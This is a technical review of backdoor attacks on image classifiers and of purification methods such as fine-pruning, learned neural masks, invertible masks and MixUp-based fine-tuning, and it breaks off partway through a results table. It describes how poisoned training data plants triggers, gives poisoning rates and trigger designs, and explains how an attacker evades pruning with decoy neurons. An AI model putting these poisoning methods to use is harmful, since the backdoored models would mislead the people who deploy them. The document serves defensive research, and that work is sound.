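# Removing neural network backdoors by fine-tuning with data augmentation and learned pruning masks

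## What a backdoor is and what it means to remove one

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when an input carries a particular trigger, such as a small sticker on a road sign. The network works normally on all other inputs. Purification means changing a trained network so that its backdoor no longer works. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

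Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, the better-known weakness of such classifiers. Wang, Yao and colleagues explain in *Neural Cleanse* that an adversarial example is a change computed for one image, and that it can fool a network nobody has tampered with. An attacker has to put a backdoor into the network, after which the same trigger works on almost any image.

*Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) proposes Neural mask Fine-Tuning (NFT), a method for removing backdoors without trying to identify the trigger. NFT trains the suspect network a little further on blends of clean images (a technique called MixUp), adjusting only the neural masks, which are numbers that scale down individual neurons. Whether a defender can remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger depends on how the backdoor got into the network and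 on what "removed" means.

### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

Training a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, until its predictions on a set of labelled examples come close to the labels. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that an attacker who controls some of those examples can install a backdoor through ordinary training, by stamping a pattern on some of the images and changing their labels to a target class.

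CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square. In their version of the attack, Karim and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent of the training images, or about 5,000. They put a 3×3 checkerboard, which covers nine of an image's 1,024 pixels, in the bottom left corner of each poisoned image and gave it the label 0, which stands for aeroplanes.

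The poisoned images include frogs, trucks and ships, all labelled "aeroplane" (class 0). Nothing in their content supports that label, and they have only the patch in common, so the easiest way for the network to reduce its error on them is to treat the patch as sufficient evidence of class 0. The network still learns to recognise frogs and trucks in the usual way from the remaining 45,000 images. After training, it classified every test image containing the patch as class 0.

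Learning a backdoor can leave visible traces in the network. In a network for handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters (small pattern detectors that the network slides across the image) that responded specifically to the trigger. A road-sign detector had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. If a backdoor depends on identifiable neurons, reducing their output may disable it.

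A user who receives a trained network will normally measure its accuracy on held-out images before accepting it. None of those images carries the patch, so the test never activates the backdoor. The backdoor also reduces accuracy on clean images only slightly, if at all. In the digit experiments with a single target class, the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an unpoisoned network, and in some cases it was lower. On CIFAR-10, Karim and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 92.96 per cent for the network with the checkerboard backdoor and 95.21 per cent for an unpoisoned one. A user would need the unpoisoned network for comparison to notice this difference.

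Let x be a clean image, y its true label and δ the trigger. The attacker wants the network to classify the triggered image, x̂ = x + δ, as the target label ŷ. The plus sign is a simplification. A patch replaces the pixels beneath it, so the difference between x̂ and x depends on the image, and some attacks warp the image rather than add a pattern.

### The attacks that defences face

Eight attacks recur in the experiments on purification.

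- BadNets stamps a small fixed patch on the image, as in the example above.
- Blend mixes a whole pattern k faintly into the image, giving αk + (1 − α)x. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced it and needed only 115 poisoned images beside some 600,000 clean ones to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time.
- Trojan uses a pattern that the attacker has designed to excite particular neurons strongly.
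- SIG adds a faint wave of light and dark stripes to the whole image. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, applied it only to images that already belonged to the target class.
- WaNet warps the image slightly and smoothly, a change that people are bad at noticing, according to *WaNet* (2021).
- LIRA learns a barely visible trigger at the same time as the network's weights.
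- ISSBA, the attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), gives every image its own invisible trigger.
- CBA, the composite attack, adds no foreign pattern at all: its trigger is a combination of features from ordinary images, for instance features of two pictures appearing together.

SIG is a "clean-label" attack, meaning that the poisoned images keep their correct labels. A person who looks through the training data will not find a frog labelled as an aeroplane, for example. However, the attacker has to poison many images. In the digit experiments of Barni and colleagues, the attack weakened rapidly once fewer than a fifth of the target class's images carried the signal. Some attacks also have an "all-to-all" form, in which the trigger shifts each class to the next one (0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on) instead of to a single target.

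The attacks also differ in the access they require. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, classifies BadNets, Blend, SIG and ISSBA as requiring only tampering with data, and Trojan, WaNet and LIRA as requiring control of the training process. The distinction matters little for purification, because the defender starts after training is over.

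### What the defender has to work with

Victims have typically outsourced training or downloaded a finished model. They can't always discard the model because, as Wang and colleagues point out, they may have no access to the original training data and no other supplier for an uncommon task. The defender therefore tries to repair the model, with full access to its weights and a small clean validation set (correctly labelled images without triggers).

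"Small" here usually means 1 to 5 per cent of the size of the training set. Karim and colleagues use 1 per cent for CIFAR-10, which is 500 images or about 50 per class. They use 3 per cent for GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and the much larger ImageNet (1,000 classes), and 5 per cent for Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). Such a set is far too small to train an accurate network from scratch, and careless fine-tuning (further training of an existing network) on it can reduce the network's accuracy. The set-up also assumes that the images are clean and resemble the data the network will process in use. This holds in the experiments because the researchers set the images aside from the training data. A real user would have to collect and check them.

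The defender does not know the trigger, the target class, or even whether the model has a backdoor. Karim and colleagues therefore apply the same procedure to every model, so models without a backdoor lose accuracy too. Their unpoisoned CIFAR-10 network went from 95.21 to 94.10 per cent accuracy after purification. A method that lowers accuracy by several points is hard to recommend as a precaution, however well it removes backdoors.

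### Measuring whether a backdoor is gone

Researchers can measure how well a defence works because they planted the backdoor themselves and can add the trigger to any test image. They rely mainly on two numbers. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. A good defence brings ASR close to zero and barely changes ACC.

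The definition of ASR needs one precaution. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) counts only inputs whose true class is not the target:

ASR = P( predicted class of x̂ = target | true class of x ≠ target )

*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, describes ASR more loosely as the number of backdoor activations divided by the number of triggered inputs. If an evaluator put the checkerboard on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and counted every answer of "aeroplane", a perfect classifier with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10 per cent, because a tenth of the images show aeroplanes. Researchers report ASRs below 5 per cent for many defences, so an error of that size would be larger than the figure they are trying to measure.

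Even when computed correctly, ASR doesn't show whether a purified model gives triggered images the right labels, because it falls whenever they stop going to the target class, wherever they go instead. The label correction rate, which Wu and colleagues call robust accuracy, is the share of triggered inputs that the purified model assigns to their true class. ASR and the label correction rate add up to at most 100 per cent, and any remainder is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to some other wrong class. The invented figures below show the difference for 1,000 triggered images, none of which belongs to the target class.

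| Model | Sent to target class | Sent to true class | Sent to another wrong class | ASR | Label correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Purified, method A | 20 | 880 | 100 | 2% | 88% |
| Purified, method B | 20 | 400 | 580 | 2% | 40% |

The two methods score equally well on ASR, but after method B the trigger still makes the model misclassify 600 of 1,000 images. That would satisfy an attacker who only wants a car to fail to recognise a stop sign, whatever label the model gives it instead.

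Such cases occur in practice. Karim and colleagues report that NFT reduces ASR to 0.12 per cent against SIG on CIFAR-10, but the label correction rate reaches only 55.18 per cent. Nearly 45 per cent of the triggered images are therefore assigned to a class that is neither the attacker's target nor the correct one. Part of that shortfall may be unrelated to the backdoor, because stripes across a whole picture make it harder to recognise. Gu and colleagues report a drop of this kind with a much smaller trigger. A road-sign detector trained without poisoned data averaged 90.0 per cent accuracy on clean images and 82.0 per cent on images with a yellow square added. A fair target for the label correction rate is therefore an unpoisoned model's accuracy on the same triggered images, which papers on purification seldom report.

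Across many pairs of attacks and defences, Wu and colleagues found that the missing share also grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) through GTSRB (43) and CIFAR-100 (100) to Tiny-ImageNet (200). When there are more wrong classes, a triggered image that is no longer classified as the target is less likely to be classified correctly.

All these measurements use the trigger that the researchers planted. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that a model can stop responding to that trigger and still keep the mechanism behind it. A low ASR is necessary for removal, but it may not be sufficient.

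### The ideal purification loss

If the defender did know the trigger, repair would be straightforward. The attack works by teaching the network to map triggered images to the wrong label, so the defender could put the same trigger on the clean validation images, keep their true labels and train a little more. The checkerboard would then become one more harmless variation, like a change of brightness, that the network learns to ignore. Karim and colleagues call the quantity that such training would minimise the ideal purification loss:

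L_ideal(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ( yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δ; θ) )

Here θ stands for the network's weights, f(xᵢ + δ; θ) is its prediction for the i-th validation image with the trigger added, and yᵢ is that image's true label. The function ℓ measures the error of one prediction and is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. The sum runs over all N images in the clean validation set. Because the loss uses the true labels, reducing it both moves predictions on triggered images away from the target class and raises the label correction rate.

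The defender has everything needed for this training except the trigger δ. Whoever trained the model kept the poisoned images that would reveal δ, and the defender can't read it directly from the model's weights. Researchers know their own triggers, so they can carry out this training as a best case for comparison. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) calls this exact purification.

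The defender can compute the ordinary loss on the same images without the trigger, but minimising it may achieve little. A backdoored network already classifies clean images well, so the loss is too small to change the weights much. Wu and colleagues observed this with a clean-label attack. At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, the backdoored model already classified 99 per cent of the fine-tuning images correctly, and fine-tuning changed its neurons' activity only slightly. At a rate of 10 per cent, the model started at 92 per cent accuracy, its neurons' activity changed much more, and it lost much of its backdoor. Wu and colleagues suggest that the difference in starting accuracy may explain this result, which would mean that backdoors are harder to remove from more accurate models by plain fine-tuning.

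### Searching for the trigger, or repairing without it

One way to deal with an unknown trigger δ is trigger synthesis, which searches for a pattern that imitates the trigger so that the model can learn to ignore it. For each class, Neural Cleanse (Wang et al.) looks for the smallest pattern that pushes images of all other classes into that class, and it treats an abnormally small pattern as the likely trigger. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen et al., 2021) introduces I-BAU, which skips the class-by-class search and trains the model against the single perturbation that most harms its predictions across the whole clean set.

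I-BAU has a direct connection to the ideal loss. It aims to solve

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ( yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δ; θ) ) ]

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation and C a limit that the defender chooses. The expression inside the maximum is the ideal purification loss for a candidate trigger. If the real trigger is a fixed addition to the image and no larger than C, it is among the candidates, so the worst case is at least as bad as the real one. Pushing the worst-case loss down to nearly zero then forces the ideal loss down with it. The defender needs no knowledge of the target class, because the formula refers only to correct labels.

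The argument depends on finding the true maximum, which no practical algorithm guarantees for a deep network. When Zeng and colleagues alternated between searching for a universal perturbation and training against it, ASR varied widely from run to run, and they designed I-BAU's more elaborate update to cope with inexact searches. Neural Cleanse needs a separate search for each class, which means ten for CIFAR-10 and a thousand for ImageNet. It also assumes that most classes are not targets, which is false for all-to-all attacks. Its search for a small patch is poorly suited to a trigger that slightly warps the entire image.

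The other response is to repair the model without searching for the trigger, by fine-tuning it on clean data, pruning it (deleting neurons that look suspicious or unnecessary), or both. This usually takes less computation and requires no guess about the trigger's shape. Zeng and colleagues objected in 2021 that a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which changes to the network are necessary, and so either leaves the backdoor partly working or loses too much clean accuracy. NFT is meant to avoid both problems. Karim and colleagues argue that the loss on blended clean images can serve as a proxy for the ideal purification loss, and they protect clean accuracy by keeping the weights fixed and learning only how much to scale down each neuron.

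## Learned masks: from fine-pruning to invertible masks

Scaling down individual neurons can remove a backdoor only if the backdoor depends on particular neurons. Researchers have built defences on that assumption since 2018, at first by deleting neurons and later by learning a scaling factor for each one. The main difficulty is identifying the backdoor neurons using only clean images.

### Deleting the neurons that clean images leave idle

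A defender without the trigger can't activate the trigger-specific neurons that Gu and colleagues found, but can notice that they are inactive on clean images. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) bases a defence on this inactivity. The defender runs the clean validation set through the network, records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and deletes neurons one by one, starting with the lowest average. The defender stops once clean accuracy has dropped by a chosen amount, about 4 per cent in the paper's experiments.

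Pruning was tested on three backdoored networks. One recognised faces and identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as the same chosen person. Another recognised spoken digits, and the third classified American traffic signs. Pruning cut the attack success rate from 99 to 0 per cent for faces, from 77 to 13 for speech and from 98 to 35 for signs. The rate fell sharply only after 68 to 82 per cent of the layer's neurons had been removed, when clean accuracy was still close to its original level.

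An attacker who expects pruning can get around it. Liu and colleagues trained a clean network, removed its idle neurons, trained the rest on poisoned data and then put the idle neurons back as decoys. A defender who prunes the least active neurons removes the decoys first. In the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23 per cent by the time the backdoor weakened. Clean and backdoor behaviour can share a neuron because a strong response can signal the trigger while a weaker one signals an ordinary feature. Deleting that neuron affects both behaviours, which is a basic limit on any defence that only deletes neurons.

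Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness. Fine-tuning on clean images alters neurons that both behaviours share but leaves idle backdoor neurons untouched, because gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if some training image activates it. Liu and colleagues therefore pruned first and then fine-tuned. On the speech network, fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 43.5 per cent, while the combination left 2 per cent against the ordinary attack and 0 per cent against the pruning-aware one. The ASR stayed higher on traffic signs, at 29 and 37 per cent respectively. The attacker there wanted any wrong answer, so every misclassified sign with a trigger counted as a success.

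### From a yes-or-no choice to a number between 0 and 1

Fine-Pruning ranks neurons by a rule of thumb. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, proposed to learn from the data which neurons to remove. Their method, ANP, gives each neuron k a number mₖ that multiplies its incoming weights:

hₖ = σ( mₖ wₖ·h + bₖ )

Here h is the output of the previous layer, wₖ is the neuron's weights, bₖ is its bias (a constant added to the input) and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The number mₖ is a neural mask. The neuron works as before when mₖ = 1 and gives the same output for every input when mₖ = 0.

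Pruning restricts each neuron's mask to 0 or 1. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 4,810 neurons by Wu and Wang's count, so there are 2⁴⁸¹⁰ possible combinations, too many to try. Gradient descent can't choose among them either, because it works by small steps and the masks can't take values between 0 and 1. The standard remedy, called relaxation, is to let each mask take any value in the interval [0,1], so that the loss changes gradually with every mask. The defender starts with all masks at 1, repeatedly moves each one a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and resets any that leave the interval to the nearest end. Learning 4,810 masks also takes far less data than relearning the network's 11 million weights.

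After this training, some masks may be 0.05 and others 0.7, so pruning still requires a decision about each neuron. ANP uses a threshold of 0.2, setting smaller masks to 0 and all others to 1, so a neuron with a mask of 0.19 is removed while one with 0.21 returns to full strength. The final network therefore differs from the one whose loss the defender minimised. Wu and Wang found that thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 worked for all four architectures they tried, whereas the right fraction of neurons to prune differed between architectures.

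Learning masks from the ordinary loss on clean images runs into the same problem as plain fine-tuning: the loss is small from the start. When Wu and Wang tried it, no mask came close to 0 and ASR stayed high throughout training. ANP therefore adds a stress test. It changes the weights and biases of all neurons by up to a fraction ε in whatever way most increases the loss, and asks for masks that keep the network accurate even then:

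min over m ∈ [0,1]ⁿ of [ α L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ ∈ [−ε, ε]ⁿ of L((m+δ)⊙w, (1+ξ)⊙b) ]

L is the loss on the clean validation set, n is the number of neurons, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's entry in the vector. The vectors δ and ξ are the relative changes to weights and biases (δ is not a trigger here), and α sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and the stress test. The defaults were α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4.

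The test works because backdoored networks fail more easily than clean ones under such changes. Backdoored networks also assign most of the images they misclassify to the target class, although no image contains the trigger. Wu and Wang explain that a backdoor neuron's output is near zero on clean images, but a suitable change to its weights and bias can activate it. Lowering the neuron's mask prevents this. ANP doesn't reconstruct a trigger, but it runs an adversarial search over neurons, rather than images, at every mask update. ANP took 242 seconds, compared with 94 for fine-tuning.

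With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18, ANP reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 97.6 to 1.2 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. A more thorough search helped in some settings and hurt in others. Against Blend at ε = 0.4, ASR rose from 0.46 per cent with a one-step search to 31.34 per cent with ten steps, because too many benign neurons began to look sensitive. At ε = 0.1, ASR fell from 65.19 to 0.90 per cent. The search evidently has to be the right strength, which a defender who can't measure ASR has to guess. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the settings on a known attack such as BadNets and reusing them.

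### Soft masks and the ℓ1 penalty

Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, found that ANP failed in two situations. With only ten clean images, perturbing the neurons no longer shifted predictions towards the target class. In a small network, removing a neuron could cut off a channel of information that clean images needed, and no threshold gave both high accuracy and low ASR. Their method, AWM, gives each weight its own mask and uses the learned mask values directly. These "soft" masks can weaken a connection without removing it, and the defender doesn't have to choose a threshold.

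AWM also moves the adversarial search from the neurons to the images:

min over m ∈ [0,1]ᵈ of [ α L(x; m⊙θ) + β max over ‖Δ‖₁ ≤ τ of L(x+Δ; m⊙θ) + γ‖m‖₁ ]

In this formula, θ contains all d weights, Δ is a single pattern added to every clean image x, and τ limits the sum of the pattern's absolute pixel values. This is the same kind of trigger synthesis as in I-BAU, except that the defender responds to the pattern by adjusting masks and leaves the weights unchanged.

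The last term is an ℓ1 penalty. Since masks can't be negative, ‖m‖₁ is their sum, and the penalty pulls each mask towards 0 with the same constant force γ. A mask keeps its value only if lowering it would increase the rest of the objective by more than γ per unit. Masks on weights that contribute nothing therefore fall to exactly 0, while masks on useful weights can stay at 1. Unlike a threshold, which makes a binary cut after training, the penalty acts during training and allows values in between. NFT's regulariser instead pulls masks towards 1.

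The main test allowed one clean image per class, or ten images in all for CIFAR-10. AWM reduced ASR to between 8.7 and 10.7 per cent against five attacks. Chai and Chen count images of the target class in ASR, so a network with no backdoor would score about 10 per cent. ANP left ASR between 14 and 76 per cent, and I-BAU left it at 89 per cent or higher. But AWM also lowered clean accuracy, from about 88 per cent to between 70 and 78.

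Most of the improvement over ANP came from the soft masks. For BadNets with ten images, switching to them raised clean accuracy from 53.3 to 73.3 per cent and cut ASR from 34.4 to 10.2 per cent. Adding the image search raised accuracy to 80.4 per cent. The value of the ℓ1 penalty is much less certain. Adding it lowered accuracy to 76.5 per cent, but in another comparison from the same paper, removing it lowered accuracy from 76.5 to 66.3 per cent. Both comparisons appear to test the same change in the same setting, so the variation between runs on ten random images is probably larger than the effect of the penalty.

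### Finding backdoor neurons by unlearning clean data

Instead of using adversarial search, two later methods deliberately damage the network's performance on clean images and use the damage to locate the backdoor. This "unlearning" changes the weights to increase the loss on the clean validation set.

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, proceed in three steps with their method RNP:

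1. Change all the weights θ to increase the loss on clean images until accuracy is no better than guessing. Call the result θ̂.
2. Freeze θ̂, give each filter a mask in [0,1], and learn the masks that minimise the loss L(m⊙θ̂) on the same images.
3. Return to the original weights θ and delete the filters whose masks fell below a threshold. The defender raises the threshold until the loss of clean accuracy becomes unacceptable.

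Step 1 changes every weight, but step 2 deliberately trains only one number per filter. If step 2 could also adjust every weight, training would undo the unlearning and reveal nothing about the backdoor. With this restriction, the network has to recover by turning down the filters that now interfere with clean classification, and Li and colleagues found that most of these filters belonged to the backdoor. Both steps are necessary. Learning masks without unlearning first did not reduce ASR, and Wu and Wang's attempt to learn masks from the clean loss alone also failed.

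With 500 clean images and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RNP reduced the average ASR over twelve attacks from 96.3 to 5.0 per cent and clean accuracy from 93.5 to 92.2 per cent. Against BadNets it deleted 41 neurons, where ANP deleted 94. The methods differed most on the FC attack, which makes the backdoor's internal features overlap with those of clean images: RNP left an ASR of 1.8 per cent and ANP 74.8 per cent. Li and colleagues also report that RNP is less effective when the attacker poisons 1 per cent of the data or less, and that it loses too much accuracy on compact architectures such as EfficientNet.

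Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, skip the learned mask and read the answer from the unlearning itself. Their method, TSBD, scores each neuron k by how far its weights moved:

NWCₖ = Σᵢ | θ̂ₖᵢ − θₖᵢ |

To check the score, they also unlearned triggered images, which a real defender couldn't do. Neurons that changed a lot in one unlearning process tended to change a lot in the other. TSBD takes the 15 per cent of neurons with the highest scores and zeroes the 70 per cent of their weights that changed most. It then fine-tunes the network with an added penalty on the size of the loss gradient, because neurons in backdoored networks had shown larger gradients than those in clean ones.

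Zeroing the weights eliminated the Blend backdoor but left clean accuracy at 82.7 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning restored accuracy to 91.4 per cent, but ASR rose back to 6.4 per cent. With the gradient penalty, ASR rose only to 2.6 per cent. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, TSBD reached an average ASR of 2.2 per cent and an accuracy of 91.7 per cent with 2,500 clean images. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) also uses weight changes during unlearning. In one example, two final-layer neurons scored 23.2 and 12.4, above the cut-off of 3.5 for suspicion.

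The explanations behind RNP and TSBD seem to conflict. Li and colleagues say unlearning erases clean neurons and largely spares the backdoor, whereas Lin and colleagues find that backdoor neurons change most. Both can be true if the easiest way to make the network misclassify clean images is to have it assign them all to the target class. The weights of the backdoor neurons would then change a great deal while the backdoor survived. In support of this, Li and colleagues observed that unlearned networks tend to give every clean image the backdoor label, and Lin and colleagues measured stronger responses in backdoor neurons after clean unlearning.

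### The same methods in other researchers' tests

Each result above comes from the team that designed the method. Lin and colleagues also reran several older defences on CIFAR-10 against their eight attacks, using the settings that BackdoorBench recommends.

| Method | What it removes or scales | Adversarial search | Clean images in original test | Average ASR in original paper | Average ASR measured by Lin and colleagues |
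|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | whole neurons | none | validation sets of three other tasks | 0–29% (range) | 54.7% |
| ANP | whole neurons | over neuron changes | 500 | 1.2% | 36.5% |
| AWM | single weights, softly | over image patterns | 10 | 9–11% (range) | not tested |
| RNP | whole filters | none | 500 | 5.0% | 29.3% |
| TSBD | single weights, then fine-tuning | none | 2,500 | 2.2% | 2.2% (own method) |

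ANP did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, which averaged 34.8 per cent. ANP's ASR against Blend was 84.9 per cent, compared with 0.46 per cent in the original paper. RNP left the SIG network's accuracy and ASR unchanged at 84.48 and 98.27 per cent, so it presumably pruned nothing important. Li and colleagues had reported an ASR of 0.43 per cent for that attack.

Lack of data can't explain the gap, because Lin and colleagues gave every method 2,500 clean images. The larger set may even have hurt RNP. In Li and colleagues' own tests with 5,000 images, clean accuracy against two attacks dropped from nearly 90 per cent to below 30. The attacks also differed in their details, and Lin and colleagues used fixed settings instead of those the original teams had chosen for their own experiments. Fixed settings are closer to a real defender's situation, since tuning against the actual backdoor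 requires the trigger. TSBD's figure still comes from its own designers and should be read with the same caution.

### Pairing each mask with its inverse

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) introduces IMS, which learns a mask together with its inverse. The inverse keeps what the mask removes and removes what it keeps, which adds a check that the earlier methods lack. If the mask separates the backdoor from the rest of the network, applying the inverse should leave a network that fails on clean images but still responds to the trigger.

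A literal inverse would split the network into two halves, neither of which would work well. IMS therefore gives each filter two learned numbers between 0 and 1: a preliminary mask a, and a selection value s that determines whether the filter is open to pruning at all. The mask a′ and inverse mask ā′ are

a′ = σ(k(a − 0.5)) + s·σ(k(0.5 − a))
ā′ = σ(k(0.5 − a)) + s·σ(k(a − 0.5))

where σ is now the sigmoid, a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and k = 20 makes the rise steep. Take a filter with a = 0.9. If s = 0, its mask is 0.9997 and its inverse mask 0.0003, so one network keeps the filter and the other loses it. If s = 1, both values equal 1 and the two networks share the filter. Like ANP, IMS trains continuous numbers to make what is nearly a binary choice, but the steep sigmoid produces that choice during training and there is no separate cut afterwards.

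Training begins with clean images only. The masked network's predictions have to match the original network's, and the inversely masked network's have to differ from them. The defender then searches for a separate perturbation of each image that changes the original network's prediction and has the same effect on the inversely masked network. That network has lost the parts most important for clean images, so the search should favour perturbations that work through the backdoor. The defender then updates a and s so that the masked network gives the perturbed images the same labels as the unperturbed ones, and repeats the search. IMS thus relies more heavily on adversarial search than AWM, which looks for one pattern common to all images.

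Dunnett and colleagues apply an ℓ1 penalty to the selection values s, which they describe as protection against excessive pruning. In their tests, a stronger penalty usually preserved slightly more accuracy but also more of the backdoor. The printed formula suggests the opposite effect, because the penalty pulls s towards 0, which makes more filters eligible for pruning.

They compared IMS with earlier methods, including NFT, across 288 combinations of eight attacks, four architectures, three datasets and three poisoning rates. The table gives medians for 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class. "Accuracy lost" is the share of the original clean accuracy that the repair removed. "Recovery shortfall" compares the label correction rate with the original clean accuracy, so 0 means triggered images are classified as well as clean ones were before the repair. FT-SAM fine-tunes all the weights with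 an optimiser that avoids sharp changes in the loss.

| Method | ASR (2 / 10 / 100 images) | Accuracy lost | Recovery shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFT | 48.6 / 52.0 / 34.5% | 8.6 / 3.8 / 1.4% | 75.0 / 70.3 / 59.0% |
| IMS | 5.6 / 4.7 / 4.2% | 17.3 / 9.8 / 6.5% | 38.9 / 28.5 / 21.2% |
| FT-SAM | 4.6 / 4.8 / 3.3% | 19.0 / 3.6 / 0.0% | 55.3 / 33.7 / 15.5% |

IMS removed far more of the backdoors than NFT did, but it lowered clean accuracy noticeably more. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM beat IMS on all three measures, so the argument for using IMS is that it restored correct labels better when there was very little data. The other learned masks did poorly. At 100 images per class, the median ASR was 16.7 per cent for ANP, 66.5 for AWM and 80.6 for RNP, against 12.4 for Fine-Pruning, the oldest method in the comparison. ANP, AWM and RNP hardly reduced clean accuracy, which suggests that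 in many cases they barely changed the network.

NFT performs much worse in Dunnett and colleagues' comparison than Karim and colleagues report. NFT keeps its masks soft and above a lower limit, and it uses neither a threshold nor an adversarial search. Dunnett and colleagues ran it as a competitor to their own method, on architectures and poisoning rates that its designers may not have tuned it for, and its results varied widely across architectures. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well NFT performs at its best, but it is some evidence against the claim that NFT works reliably without adjustment.

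IMS can also fail. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger pictures, it left BadNets with an ASR of 90.1 per cent at 10 images per class and 63.0 per cent at 100. Its results can also depend heavily on the strength of the ℓ1 penalty. For an attack that generates a new trigger for each image, raising the penalty strength from 10 to 15 increased ASR on traffic signs from 1.1 to 52.1 per cent. The loss of clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so a defender who measured only clean accuracy would have had almost no sign that the repair had failed.

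## MixUp and other augmentations as defences before NFT

NFT uses data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the available images, instead of an adversarial search. Researchers have long used augmentation to make classifiers more accurate, and they had tried it against backdoors before NFT, with very uneven results. Much depends on whether a defender alters images while a network first learns from poisoned data, or alters clean images later to repair a network that already has a backdoor.

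### Blending images and labels

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training networks on weighted averages of pairs of images. For two images xᵢ and xⱼ with labels yᵢ and yⱼ, the blended example is

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ
ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Each label is a list with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1 from the distribution Beta(α, α). With α = 1, all values of λ are equally likely. A smaller α favours values near 0 or 1, which leave one of the two images almost unchanged. As α approaches 0, MixUp becomes ordinary training.

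For example, MixUp might blend a frog picture and a truck picture from CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the frog picture and 100 in the truck picture becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The result looks like a frog with a faint truck showing through it. Frogs are class 6 and trucks are class 9 (counting from 0), so the blended label is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.7, 0, 0, 0.3).

The loss on this example is −0.7 log p(frog) − 0.3 log p(truck), where p is the probability that the network gives each class. Its minimum is 0.61, when p(frog) is 0.7 and p(truck) is 0.3. A network that gives frog 0.99 and truck 0.001 has a loss of 2.08, even if it classifies both original pictures perfectly. MixUp can therefore change the weights of a network whose ordinary loss on clean images is already close to zero, as is usual in backdoor repair.

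MixUp reduced the test error of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 5.6 to 4.2 per cent. It also made networks less prone to memorising wrong labels. When Zhang and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of the training labels with random ones, an ordinary network learned almost all of the wrong labels and ended with a test error of 16.6 per cent. With MixUp at α = 8, the network learned few of them and the test error was 6.4 per cent. Poisoned images often have wrong labels too, so this gave some reason to expect that MixUp would help against backdoors. The comparison is limited, though, because a network can learn a trigger's pattern like any other feature, whereas it can only memorise random errors one at a time.

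Two related augmentations alter regions of the image. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) introduced Cutout, which blanks out a square at a random position and keeps the label. The best square for CIFAR-10 was 16×16 pixels, a quarter of the image. *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) fills a rectangle with the same region of another image and mixes the labels in proportion to area. With λ = 0.7, a square between 17 and 18 pixels wide would show part of the truck, and the label would be the same as in the MixUp example.

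MixUp makes a small patch trigger fainter but always leaves it in the picture. Cutout and CutMix leave the trigger at full strength in some pictures and remove all or part of it from others.

### Augmentation while learning from poisoned data

Victims who can't fully trust their dataset and haven't yet trained a model can augment every training image, including any poisoned ones. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* by training a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10. They put a 4×4 patch on either 500 or all 5,000 training images of a target class, without changing any labels, and then measured how often the network classified patched images of another class as the target.

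The 2020 figures are averages over four runs. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the 2020 paper, repeated the experiment with 20 runs. Each cell below gives the 2020 figure first.

| Augmentation | ASR, whole class patched | Clean accuracy | ASR, 10% of class patched | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
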